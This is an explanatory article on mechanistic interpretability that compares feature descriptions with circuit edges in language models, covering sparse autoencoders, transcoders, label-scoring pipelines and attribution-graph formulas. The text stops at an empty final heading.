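# Features and circuit edges: how two levels of explaining a neural network relate

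## What are features, edges and circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of the work concerns language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Researchers explain these models at two levels. At one level, they catalogue *features*, internal units that often match a nameable concept, such as a unit that is active on text about Texas. At the other, they map *edges*, the connections through which one unit influences another. A *circuit* is a set of units and edges that together produce some behaviour.

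Whether circuits add anything to a catalogue of features is an open question. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) takes the common view that features show what information a model encodes, while only circuits show how the model extracts and uses it. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues likewise hold that representations alone cannot explain how a model does things. This is plausible, but a full enough description of every feature might already contain the circuits, and then tracing edges would only be a convenient way of displaying known facts. The two accounts are *redundant* if one can be fully derived from the other, and *complementary* if each predicts something that the other does not.

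### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", a block of simple units called neurons) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither of them overwrites the vector. They add their outputs to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

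$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what each layer's attention heads and MLP have added.

Because of this sum, it makes sense to speak of direct connections between distant parts of the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to by linear projection, or multiplication by a fixed matrix. What a head adds in layer 2 is still a separate term in the input to a component in layer 20. In circuits from Pythia, a family of open models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 62.2% of edges bypass at least one layer in the 70-million-parameter model and 88.7% do in the 410-million-parameter model, though the larger model also has more layers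 to bypass. Transformers rescale the vector before each component reads it, but researchers usually treat the scaling factor as fixed for a given input, which keeps the sum intact.

An attention head has two parts that researchers can study separately. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call them the QK unit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV unit, which determines what information it then moves. Some methods of tracing edges cover only the OV unit.

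### Why neurons mix meanings

Single neurons are rarely interpretable, even though they are the obvious thing to describe, because the same neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), an early attempt to build circuits from finer parts, did not use neurons for this reason.

The standard explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so a model that represents more concepts than that must let their directions overlap. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120° to each other. When the first is active at strength 1, a reading along the second gives cos 120° = −0.5, although the second feature is absent. Such false readings do little harm if few features are active at once and a threshold discards weak or negative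 readings. They also shrink as the number of dimensions grows. In 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√2500, or 0.02. A wide model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions with only modest noise, but each neuron then helps represent many features.

Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to have mixed meanings even though there were no more features than neurons. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, there is reason to look at directions instead of neurons as long as concepts don't line up with neurons.

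### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, simpler network that searches for such directions. It takes a vector $h$ from one place in the model and learns to rewrite it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx W_{\text{out}}\,z, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. The matching row of $W_{\text{in}}$, the feature's encoder vector, is the pattern that the feature detects. The matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$, its decoder vector, is the direction that the feature stands for. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the activations, which leaves most of $z$ at zero on any given token. The SAE learns its features without being given a list of concepts, and researchers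 name them afterwards, largely by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

An SAE describes the model's activity at one place but not the computation between places. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why this makes circuits hard to study. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so its output does not simply scale with its input. Tracing how one SAE feature influences another through an MLP layer would require accounting for all of those neurons.

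A *transcoder* gets round this by imitating the MLP layer itself:

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})$$

A transcoder's encoder takes the input to an MLP layer, and its decoder predicts the layer's output. Each feature is a small step of computation that adds a particular direction to the predicted output when a particular pattern appears in the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also add to the predicted outputs of later MLP layers.

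Transcoders imitate MLP layers imperfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. They excluded prompts where the original model's prediction was wrong or highly confident. On 50% of the remaining prompts, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's. Any error in the transcoder's features carries over to the edges between them.

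### Nodes, edges and circuits in one example

A competent model continues the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of that work, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model first arrived at "Texas" and then reached "Austin" from the ideas "Texas" and "say a capital". The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes a similar intermediate step in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. In that model, "Texas" features become active before "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths also lead directly from Dallas to Austin.

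In a simplified version of the example, "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" are *nodes*. An *edge* is a directed connection through which one node directly influences another. The edges here are Dallas → Texas, Texas → say Austin, and the shortcut Dallas → say Austin. "Dallas" also influences "say Austin" through "Texas", but that is a path of two edges, not a separate edge. A *circuit* is a proposed mechanism that includes only part of the model, such as these three nodes and three edges.

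*Ablation* means removing part of a network to see how its answer changes. The experimenter sets a node's activity to zero, or to a replacement value such as its average over many texts. Ablating the node "Texas" removes its contribution to everything downstream. The input to "say Austin" is a sum, so the experimenter can ablate just the edge Texas → say Austin by removing the Texas term from that sum, leaving the direct contributions of "Texas" to other nodes unchanged.

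Researchers measure a circuit's *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own, by ablating everything *outside* it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a task with many prompts. Researchers score all the edges and keep the smallest set of top-ranked ones that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on held-out examples. The score is typically some version of what *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) calls an edge's indirect effect, which is how much corrupting the edge reduces the model's performance. A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under these conditions, but a different set of edges might do so equally well.

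### Three things called an edge

Researchers use the word "edge" at several grains, and a finding at one grain need not hold at another.

In much of the literature, the nodes are whole components, and an edge means that the output of one attention head or MLP layer matters to the input of another. Barez and colleagues connect this approach with the search for circuits behind a general capability, which researchers represent by a dataset of prompts. The circuits are fairly compact. Those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contain 30.9% of the edges in the smallest Pythia model it covers and only 2.8% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Ameisen and colleagues object that large components play many unrelated roles across the texts a model handles. If so, an edge between two heads may stand for many different things.

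Their own graphs use features as nodes, and each graph covers a single prompt. An edge is the linear effect of one active feature on another. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph to the edges that most influence the output. To keep the effects linear, they hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model produced on that prompt. In the Dallas case, such a graph can show what information a head carried from the token "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

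Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address that omission in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using another kind of edge. The nodes are again components, but each edge is a *signal*, the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction to which the receiving head's QK matrix is sensitive. They split the earlier outputs into such parts and remove them one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed parts become the edges. Two components joined by a single edge on a coarse map may therefore have several signals between them, and which ones matter can change with the prompt.

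This last grain complicates the comparison of features with edges. A signal, much like a feature, is a direction in the residual stream, and Franco and colleagues label their signals in words by adapting a procedure for SAE features. If a map of heads becomes more informative once it includes signals, some of the gain may come from the added feature-like information rather than from the edges.

### Role and usage mode

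A feature's *role* is what it does, considered on its own: which inputs activate it and which outputs it promotes or suppresses. For example, a "Texas" feature might activate on mentions of the state and its cities and make Texan names more likely.

A *usage mode* is a recurring pattern in how a model uses an edge, or a node's whole set of edges. It covers which inputs the edges are active on, what they carry, and whether they promote or suppress what they feed into. Suppose the "Texas" feature feeds "say Austin" when a prompt asks for a capital, and feeds features for football teams when the prompt is about sport. It would then have one role and two usage modes. "Usage mode" is a working term, not an established one in the literature. Franco and colleagues describe the closest idea, reporting that attention heads receive systematically different signals when prompts for the same task are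 worded differently. Usage modes are worth recording separately only if someone who knew the role and could see the prompt would not have guessed them.

### Two tests of redundancy

The first test is whether someone can compute one account from the other. The answer depends largely on what counts as a description of a feature. Nobody can calculate an edge from the label "Texas" alone, but the features' encoder and decoder vectors make a partial calculation possible. Multiplying the decoder vector of "Texas" through the model's intervening matrices and into the encoder vector of "say Austin" gives a fixed connection strength. Some of these strengths may only be by-products of features sharing dimensions, though, and none of them shows whether "Texas" is active on a particular prompt. Someone might also derive features from edges. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the input to a feature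 equals the sum of its incoming edges, so anyone who had all the edges on all prompts could work out when the feature is active, which is a large part of its role.

The second test is whether the two accounts ever predict different results when someone changes the model's internals. To check the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones. That is a sensible check, but it cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict a move from Austin towards Sacramento. Ablating "Texas" in Gemma-2 2B would distinguish them better. Someone who knew only the feature's role would expect Austin to lose its support, while someone who also knew about the shortcut from Dallas would expect part of that support to remain. Cutting the single edge Texas → say Austin would separate the accounts further, since the role of "Texas" gives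 no basis for a definite prediction about one recipient among many.

Matching the original model's ordinary output is weak evidence that a substitute model works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their substitute model until it reproduces the original's activity on a prompt exactly, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. They therefore perturb features in both models and compare the responses, calling the degree of match "mechanistic faithfulness". The results were generally consistent with their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

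The tests of derivation and intervention can give opposite results. An edge that can be calculated from the weights alone may still surprise a researcher who has read only the feature descriptions. An edge that can't be derived from any description may also make no difference to any intervention that anyone performs.

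## How much does a description of a single feature explain?

In most catalogues, a feature's description is a *label*, a short phrase that a language model writes after reading some texts that activate the feature. Researchers can produce millions of labels, but some are wrong, and even a correct one describes only part of what the feature does.

### From activating texts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they showed another language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked it to propose a label for the common pattern. One feature, for example, was active on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression". Its label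 describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The choice of excerpts affects the labels. When the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to fit weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range led to broader labels, some too broad to be informative. A feature that never activates in the sample gets no label. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, about 15% of features were inactive throughout this sample, but only 1% were inactive on text closer to the dictionary's training data.

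### What the scores measure

To check a label, the pipeline passes it to a scorer, usually another language model, along with a mix of activating and non-activating excerpts. The scores differ in what the scorer has to do. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts, and compared those ratings with each score:

| Score | What the scorer does | Rank correlation with human ratings |
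|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token; the score is the correlation with the true activations | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the excerpt with and without the label, which should help more on activating excerpts | 0.34 |
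| Embedding | Measures how similar the label and the excerpt are in meaning | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. If a feature is active on "return" only in financial texts, the label "the word 'return'" names the right token but omits the context. That label would score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

These scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the labels' wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. For three of the four scores tested, the ten or twenty best features on one draw overlapped with the best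 on another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing had matched human ratings best, but it was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

A high score does not even show that the label helped the scorer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Each excerpt was 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating excerpts. A rule that ignores both the label and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers and 0.5 for guessing. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code.

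The scorers rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, and Chen did not find that it changed the ranking of features. When Chen cut the excerpts at random positions, one commercial scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones, so the labels carry information about when a feature is active. But a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation from token to token unpredicted, so a catalogue of labels is far from a full description of even the features' own activity.

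Further testing can correct some labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that writes new test sentences for a label and revises the label based on the results. One feature was originally labeled as being about knowledge and understanding of technology, but it responded mainly to informal French phrasing. For another feature, labels about code and about medical research did comparably well, and the agent flagged the feature as having no single meaning. A refined label ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. These percentages are limited evidence that refining improves labels, because up to four refined labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time.

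### The input side and the output side

A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes only the input side of its role. The output side is what the feature promotes or suppresses in the model's predictions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two sides together suggest the feature's likely function, which is to promote the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

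They describe the output side in two ways. The cheaper method, VocabProj, takes the feature's decoder vector $v_f$ and applies the step that normally turns the model's final vector into *logits*, the raw scores for each possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged, so they don't reflect what the later layers do with the feature. TokenChange accounts for those layers by fixing the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random excerpts, and recording which tokens' logits change most on average. With either method, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a label.

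To test whether a label describes what activates a feature, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model use the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, then checked whether the feature was more active on the first five. To test whether the label describes the feature's effect on output, they had the model being explained write text while they amplified the feature, and again while they amplified each of two random features. A judge model was then asked to pick the text that matched the label. Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

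The gap on the output test was moderate. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right text 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy. Still, guessing would give 33%, so someone who knows only what activates a feature can evidently predict some of its effects.

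The tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses can also help predict what text activates it. Neuronpedia lists some features as "dead" because no text in its sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for such features from these tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers.

Some features are easy to describe by the inputs that activate them or by their effect on the output, but not by both. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that promotes words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately for how well they capture a pattern in the input and how understandable their effect on the output is. Few features scored high on both.

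### Equivalent, Shift and Break

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often the two sides differ in meaning. They sampled 250 features from one family of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, 50 from each of five layers. For each feature, an automated agent wrote an input label, an output label and a statement of how the two connect, then revised them for up to ten rounds in response to test results.

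The input test used prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. A label passed if at least 80% of the prompts in each group gave the expected result. For the output test, the agent amplified the feature in texts where it was already active and recorded the change $\Delta(v)$ in the logit of each token $v$. Let $T^+$ be the 30 tokens whose logits rose most and $T^-$ the 30 whose logits fell most, and let $a_v$ be 1 if a judge model considers that token $v$ fits the label and 0 if not. The score is

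$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

and the label passes at 0.5. Suppose that the promoted tokens rise by 6 in total, that the label covers 5 of this, and that it also covers a token that fell by 1. The score is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the subtraction, a label could pass simply by being vague enough to cover everything.

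Both labels passed for 215 features. A language model then sorted these features into three relations, and the researchers reviewed its decisions:

- **Equivalent** (29.3%): both sides express the same core concept.
- **Shift** (63.7%): the concepts differ, but the evidence supports a link between them. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia.
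- **Break** (7.0%): both labels hold up, but the evidence does not establish a connection. One such feature activates on "progress" and related words, and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

Shift and Break together make up 70.7% of the 215 features, so it is fairly safe to say that most features in this pool are not Equivalent. The sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way, and even if all 35 excluded features were Equivalent, 61% of the 250 would still be Shift or Break.

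Whether the figure holds for other models and dictionaries is much less clear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the labels covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the labels. These results also suggest that the input and output sides differ more often than not, but those features came from Gemma dictionaries too.

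The categories are also uncertain. When two of the researchers independently classified 40 features, they agreed on 70.0% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.576. Equivalent and Shift are particularly hard to tell apart. A feature that activates on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a Shift, although one could reasonably call both sides legal language. Some Breaks may also have been classified as Shifts, because the classifier was given the agent's own statement of how the two sides connect.

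More importantly for the question of redundancy, two labels can differ in meaning even when one is easy to guess from the other, as when a tourism feature promotes the names of resorts. The 70.7% therefore does not measure how much the output label adds for someone who already knows the input label. The score of 49.2% in the earlier output test comes closer to measuring this, and it suggests that input labels are informative about outputs but far from sufficient. The newer study does support the claim that, in this family of dictionaries, one label usually cannot replace the other.

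### What a correct label leaves open

Even if both labels for a feature are right, they do not explain why the feature was active on a particular input. Liu and colleagues describe a layer-18 feature that depends on earlier tokens. They tried nearly all of the model's 256,000 tokens one at a time, and none activated it. When they put "Despite" in front, 39 of them activated it, including "flawless" and "reassurance". A good label can describe this pattern, but it does not identify which attention heads brought the information forward from "Despite". It also does not show whether the feature is active for the same reason each time, which researchers can examine by grouping its activations by cause.

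The output label is similarly incomplete because it describes a feature's total effect on the predicted token through all later layers. If the "Texas" feature promotes "Austin" through one later feature and suppresses it through another, the label reflects only the net effect. It also doesn't identify which later features use "Texas".

Thresholds create a further difficulty when several features act together. If "say Austin" activates only when its total input exceeds 1, and "Texas" and "say a capital" each contribute 0.6, then neither feature can activate it alone, but together they contribute 1.2 and activate it. In separate tests at this strength, neither feature would promote "Austin" through this route, so even a complete set of correct single-feature results would miss their combined effect.

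Several features can also share a concept without interacting in this way. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) studies *steering*, in which researchers amplify features to push a model towards some behaviour. It reports that steering is less effective than it could be when researchers choose only the features most strongly associated with the behaviour. Features whose directions closely matched the behaviour's tended to be similarly effective, and adding them may help. The idea behind this is feature splitting, in which a dictionary spreads one concept over several narrower features. A label for one of these features doesn't show how much of the concept lies in the others.

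### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary does not reproduce the model's activity exactly, so some of that activity belongs to no feature. The model's vector is the dictionary's reconstruction plus a remainder:

$$h = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}} + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{out}}$ is a constant vector that the dictionary learns and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Later layers read all of $h$, including $\varepsilon$. If a later unit reads along a direction $u$, the error contributes $u \cdot \varepsilon$ to its input, and no feature label accounts for that contribution. A small error can still matter if much of it lies along a direction that later components use. Errors can also accumulate when a dictionary replaces many layers at once, as in the experiment by Ameisen and colleagues.

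A small error does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, either. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work in which SAEs that did well on reconstruction and sparsity found only a small subset of the true features. They also cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when their random starting points differ.

This weakness of feature accounts also affects edges between features, which inherit the dictionary's errors. Edges between whole attention heads and MLP layers avoid the problem because they include everything a component writes, whether or not any feature captures it, but they are harder to interpret.

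### When a feature description is enough

These gaps matter little for some purposes. Labels are also cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200 and that scoring 100,000 labels by detection costs $588. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write labels from decoder vectors alone, so nobody has to collect activating texts for each new feature. An attribution graph, by contrast, covers a single prompt, and someone has to build and read a new graph for each additional prompt.

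Features are also easy to search. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can take a plain-language request, such as one for features related to Spanish, and look for features whose activations separate prompts on that topic from other prompts. The features it found for five language families, Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content were all significantly more active on matching prompts than on random ones. Most initial candidates were poor, however, and a final check by a language model kept only 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

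Monitoring a model for a known concept requires a feature that is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. A well-tested input label is enough for this, because monitoring doesn't require knowing how the model arrived at the concept. But a feature may not be the best tool, since Van der Ben and colleagues note that SAEs do not consistently outperform simpler methods on practical tasks.

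Steering depends instead on how the feature affects the output. The experimenter sets the feature's activation directly, so its usual causes no longer matter, and the route through later layers matters only if the result is not what the experimenter wanted. Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three, which made it competitive with methods that need labelled data. Liu and colleagues did not see this gain when they applied the same filter to Gemma-2-2B, though choosing features using both input and output labels improved steering by 23.2% over no filter. Arad and colleagues' result came from the larger Gemma-2-9B, with a different judge and a different way of setting the steering strength, so it may still hold there.

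## What does an edge between two features measure, and what does it add?

An edge between two features measures how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the input of another. For transcoder features, a simple formula gives this amount and shows how much of the edge someone could work out from the features themselves.

### The transcoder edge

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, both at the same token. Let $z_s$ be the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. When the source is active, it adds $z_s d_s$ to the residual stream. The target's input is the dot product of the stream with $e_t$. Since the stream is a sum, this dot product splits into one term for each thing that earlier layers have added, and the source's term is

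$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Dunefsky and colleagues point out that only the first factor depends on the text. The second factor, the *virtual weight*, is fixed once the transcoders are trained. Suppose the virtual weight from "Texas" to some later feature is 0.2. The edge is 1 when "Texas" has an activation of 5, 0.4 when its activation is 2, and 0 when it is inactive. A large virtual weight may never matter, because the two features may never be active on the same text.

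An edge measures a contribution to the target's input, before the threshold is applied. Suppose the target's threshold is 1 and its total input is 3. Removing an edge of 1 lowers its activation from 3 to 2. If the total input is 1.5, removing the same edge takes the input below the threshold, and the activation drops from 1.5 to 0.

Having one fixed factor helps researchers generalise beyond a single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature after an MLP layer that seems to depend on a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt can confirm the dependence there, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. The connection between SAE features on either side of the MLP changes in strength with the input, so it can't settle these questions either. With transcoders, researchers can calculate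 the virtual weights from the Polish and English surname features without running a prompt. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, call this property "edge invariance". They infer that if a feature was the main contributor to a target on one prompt, it will probably activate the target again when it is active on another, unless features with negative edges have also become active.

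### Edges that pass through attention

In the Dallas prompt, the word "Dallas" comes before the position where the model has to produce "Austin", so an attention head must carry information from one token to the other. If a single head $h$ does this, the edge becomes

$$z_s\,\alpha_h\,(e_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s)$$

where $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the head's OV matrix and $\alpha_h$ is how strongly the head attends from the target's token to the source's. Suppose the source is active at 5 and the product in brackets is 0.4. With an attention of 0.5 the edge is 1, and with an attention of 0.05 it is only 0.1. The feature is equally active in both cases and no weight has changed.

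Many heads can carry the same feature, and one head can pass it on to another. An attribution graph adds up all of these routes. Ameisen and colleagues define its edges, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

The formula sums over layers because a cross-layer feature writes to several of them, with a separate decoder vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ for each. The Jacobian $J_\ell$, a matrix of derivatives, describes how a small change in the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the source's token affects the stream at the target's token, where the target reads it. The calculation blocks derivatives through the MLP layers, so $J_\ell$ covers only effects carried by the stream itself and by attention heads.

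Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the stream because a feature's contribution would otherwise be hard to define. Strengthening "Texas" at the "Dallas" token could make a head attend more to that token and so carry more of every feature there. Rescaling divides the stream by a number that depends on the size of the whole vector, so strengthening one feature can shrink the contributions of all the others.

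With both frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds, so a feature's incoming edges add up to its input. This also means the edges take little computation to find. In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that one backward pass from a target gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on it. Ablating the features one by one would take a separate run of the model for each.

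The edges are exact only for a substitute model in which these parts stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences between the models grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen denominators are partly responsible.

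They also tested whether the graphs predict which features affect which others, using an *influence score*. The score scales each node's incoming edges so their absolute values sum to 1, multiplies the edges along each path between two features, and adds the products. It had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one in the original model. That is high enough to help choose which experiments to run, but the experiments are still needed.

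### Edges measured against a behaviour

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the word "edge" for a different quantity. Its method starts from a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch), and a metric $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For an upstream feature with activation $u$ and a downstream feature with activation $d$, the edge is approximately

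$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

with both derivatives taken on the clean prompt. Suppose that a feature for singular nouns is active at 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". It raises a feature for singular verbs by 0.5 per unit, and that feature lowers the metric by 0.3 per unit. The edge is then −0.3 × 0.5 × (0 − 2) = 0.3, a small push towards "are" when the plural value replaces the singular one. Where two features in the residual stream are also linked through an attention or MLP feature between them, the method subtracts that route so that it isn't counted twice.

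An edge in a sparse feature circuit can be zero when the edge in an attribution graph is large. A feature that marks any noun, singular or plural, would be equally active on both prompts, so its edge to the verb feature would be zero even if it were the main reason the verb feature was active. An edge into a feature that does not affect the metric is also zero. An attribution graph, before pruning, shows what made a feature active on one prompt, whereas a sparse feature circuit shows what carries the difference between two prompts to the answer.

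The gradient version is also an estimate. It uses the slope at one point, which can mislead if the real change is large enough to push a feature across its threshold. Hanna and colleagues, who include two developers of attribution graphs, describe gradient methods as faster than ablation but lower in quality. However, the gradient method works with ordinary SAEs, and its formula does not require frozen attention patterns. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also averages edges over a dataset, which helps for studying a task rather than a single prompt, though an edge that is positive on half the examples and negative on the other half can average to zero.

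### Two networks with the same features

All of these formulas would be a convenience if the wiring followed from what each feature does singly. A small example shows that it does not. Each of the two networks below has an input feature A, intermediate features B and C, and an output Y. In Network 1, A feeds B and C in parallel. In Network 2, A feeds B, B feeds C, and A also has a shortcut to Y. With A = 1:

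| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | B = A, C = A, Y = B + C | B = A, C = B, Y = A + C |
| Activations of A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Y with nothing removed | 2 | 2 |
| Y with A removed | 0 | 0 |
| Y with B removed | 1 | 1 |
| Y with C removed | 1 | 1 |
| Y with B and C removed | 0 | 1 |
| C with B removed | 1 | 0 |

The activations in the two networks also match for every other value of A, so collecting more text would not distinguish them. Steering one feature at a time would not help either, because setting B to 3 gives Y = 4 in both networks, and so does setting C to 3. In both networks, the influence scores on Y are 1 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. A researcher who described every feature by its activations and its total effect on the output would therefore describe both networks identically, even though their mechanisms differ.

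Removing B and C together distinguishes the networks, because it cuts both routes to Y in Network 1 but leaves the shortcut from A intact in Network 2. Measuring an intermediate feature also distinguishes them. Removing B leaves C unchanged in Network 1 but turns it off in Network 2.

The example shows only that activations and single-feature effects on the output are not enough to determine the wiring. It might still be possible to compute the wiring from the features' encoder and decoder vectors, which would differ between the two networks. Methods such as VocabProj, which read a feature's *direct* effect on the output from its decoder vector, would also show that B has no direct connection to Y in Network 2. But that amounts to measuring the edge from B to Y, so it goes beyond B's total effect.

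Ameisen and colleagues had to make a similar choice between parallel and serial wiring in their 18-layer model. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. One group of features concerns sport and another concerns Michael Jordan. Ablating either group has a large effect on the prediction, which alone would fit either a chain or two parallel routes. But ablating each group has a comparatively small effect on the other, which supports the parallel routes in the graph.

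### From Dallas to Austin

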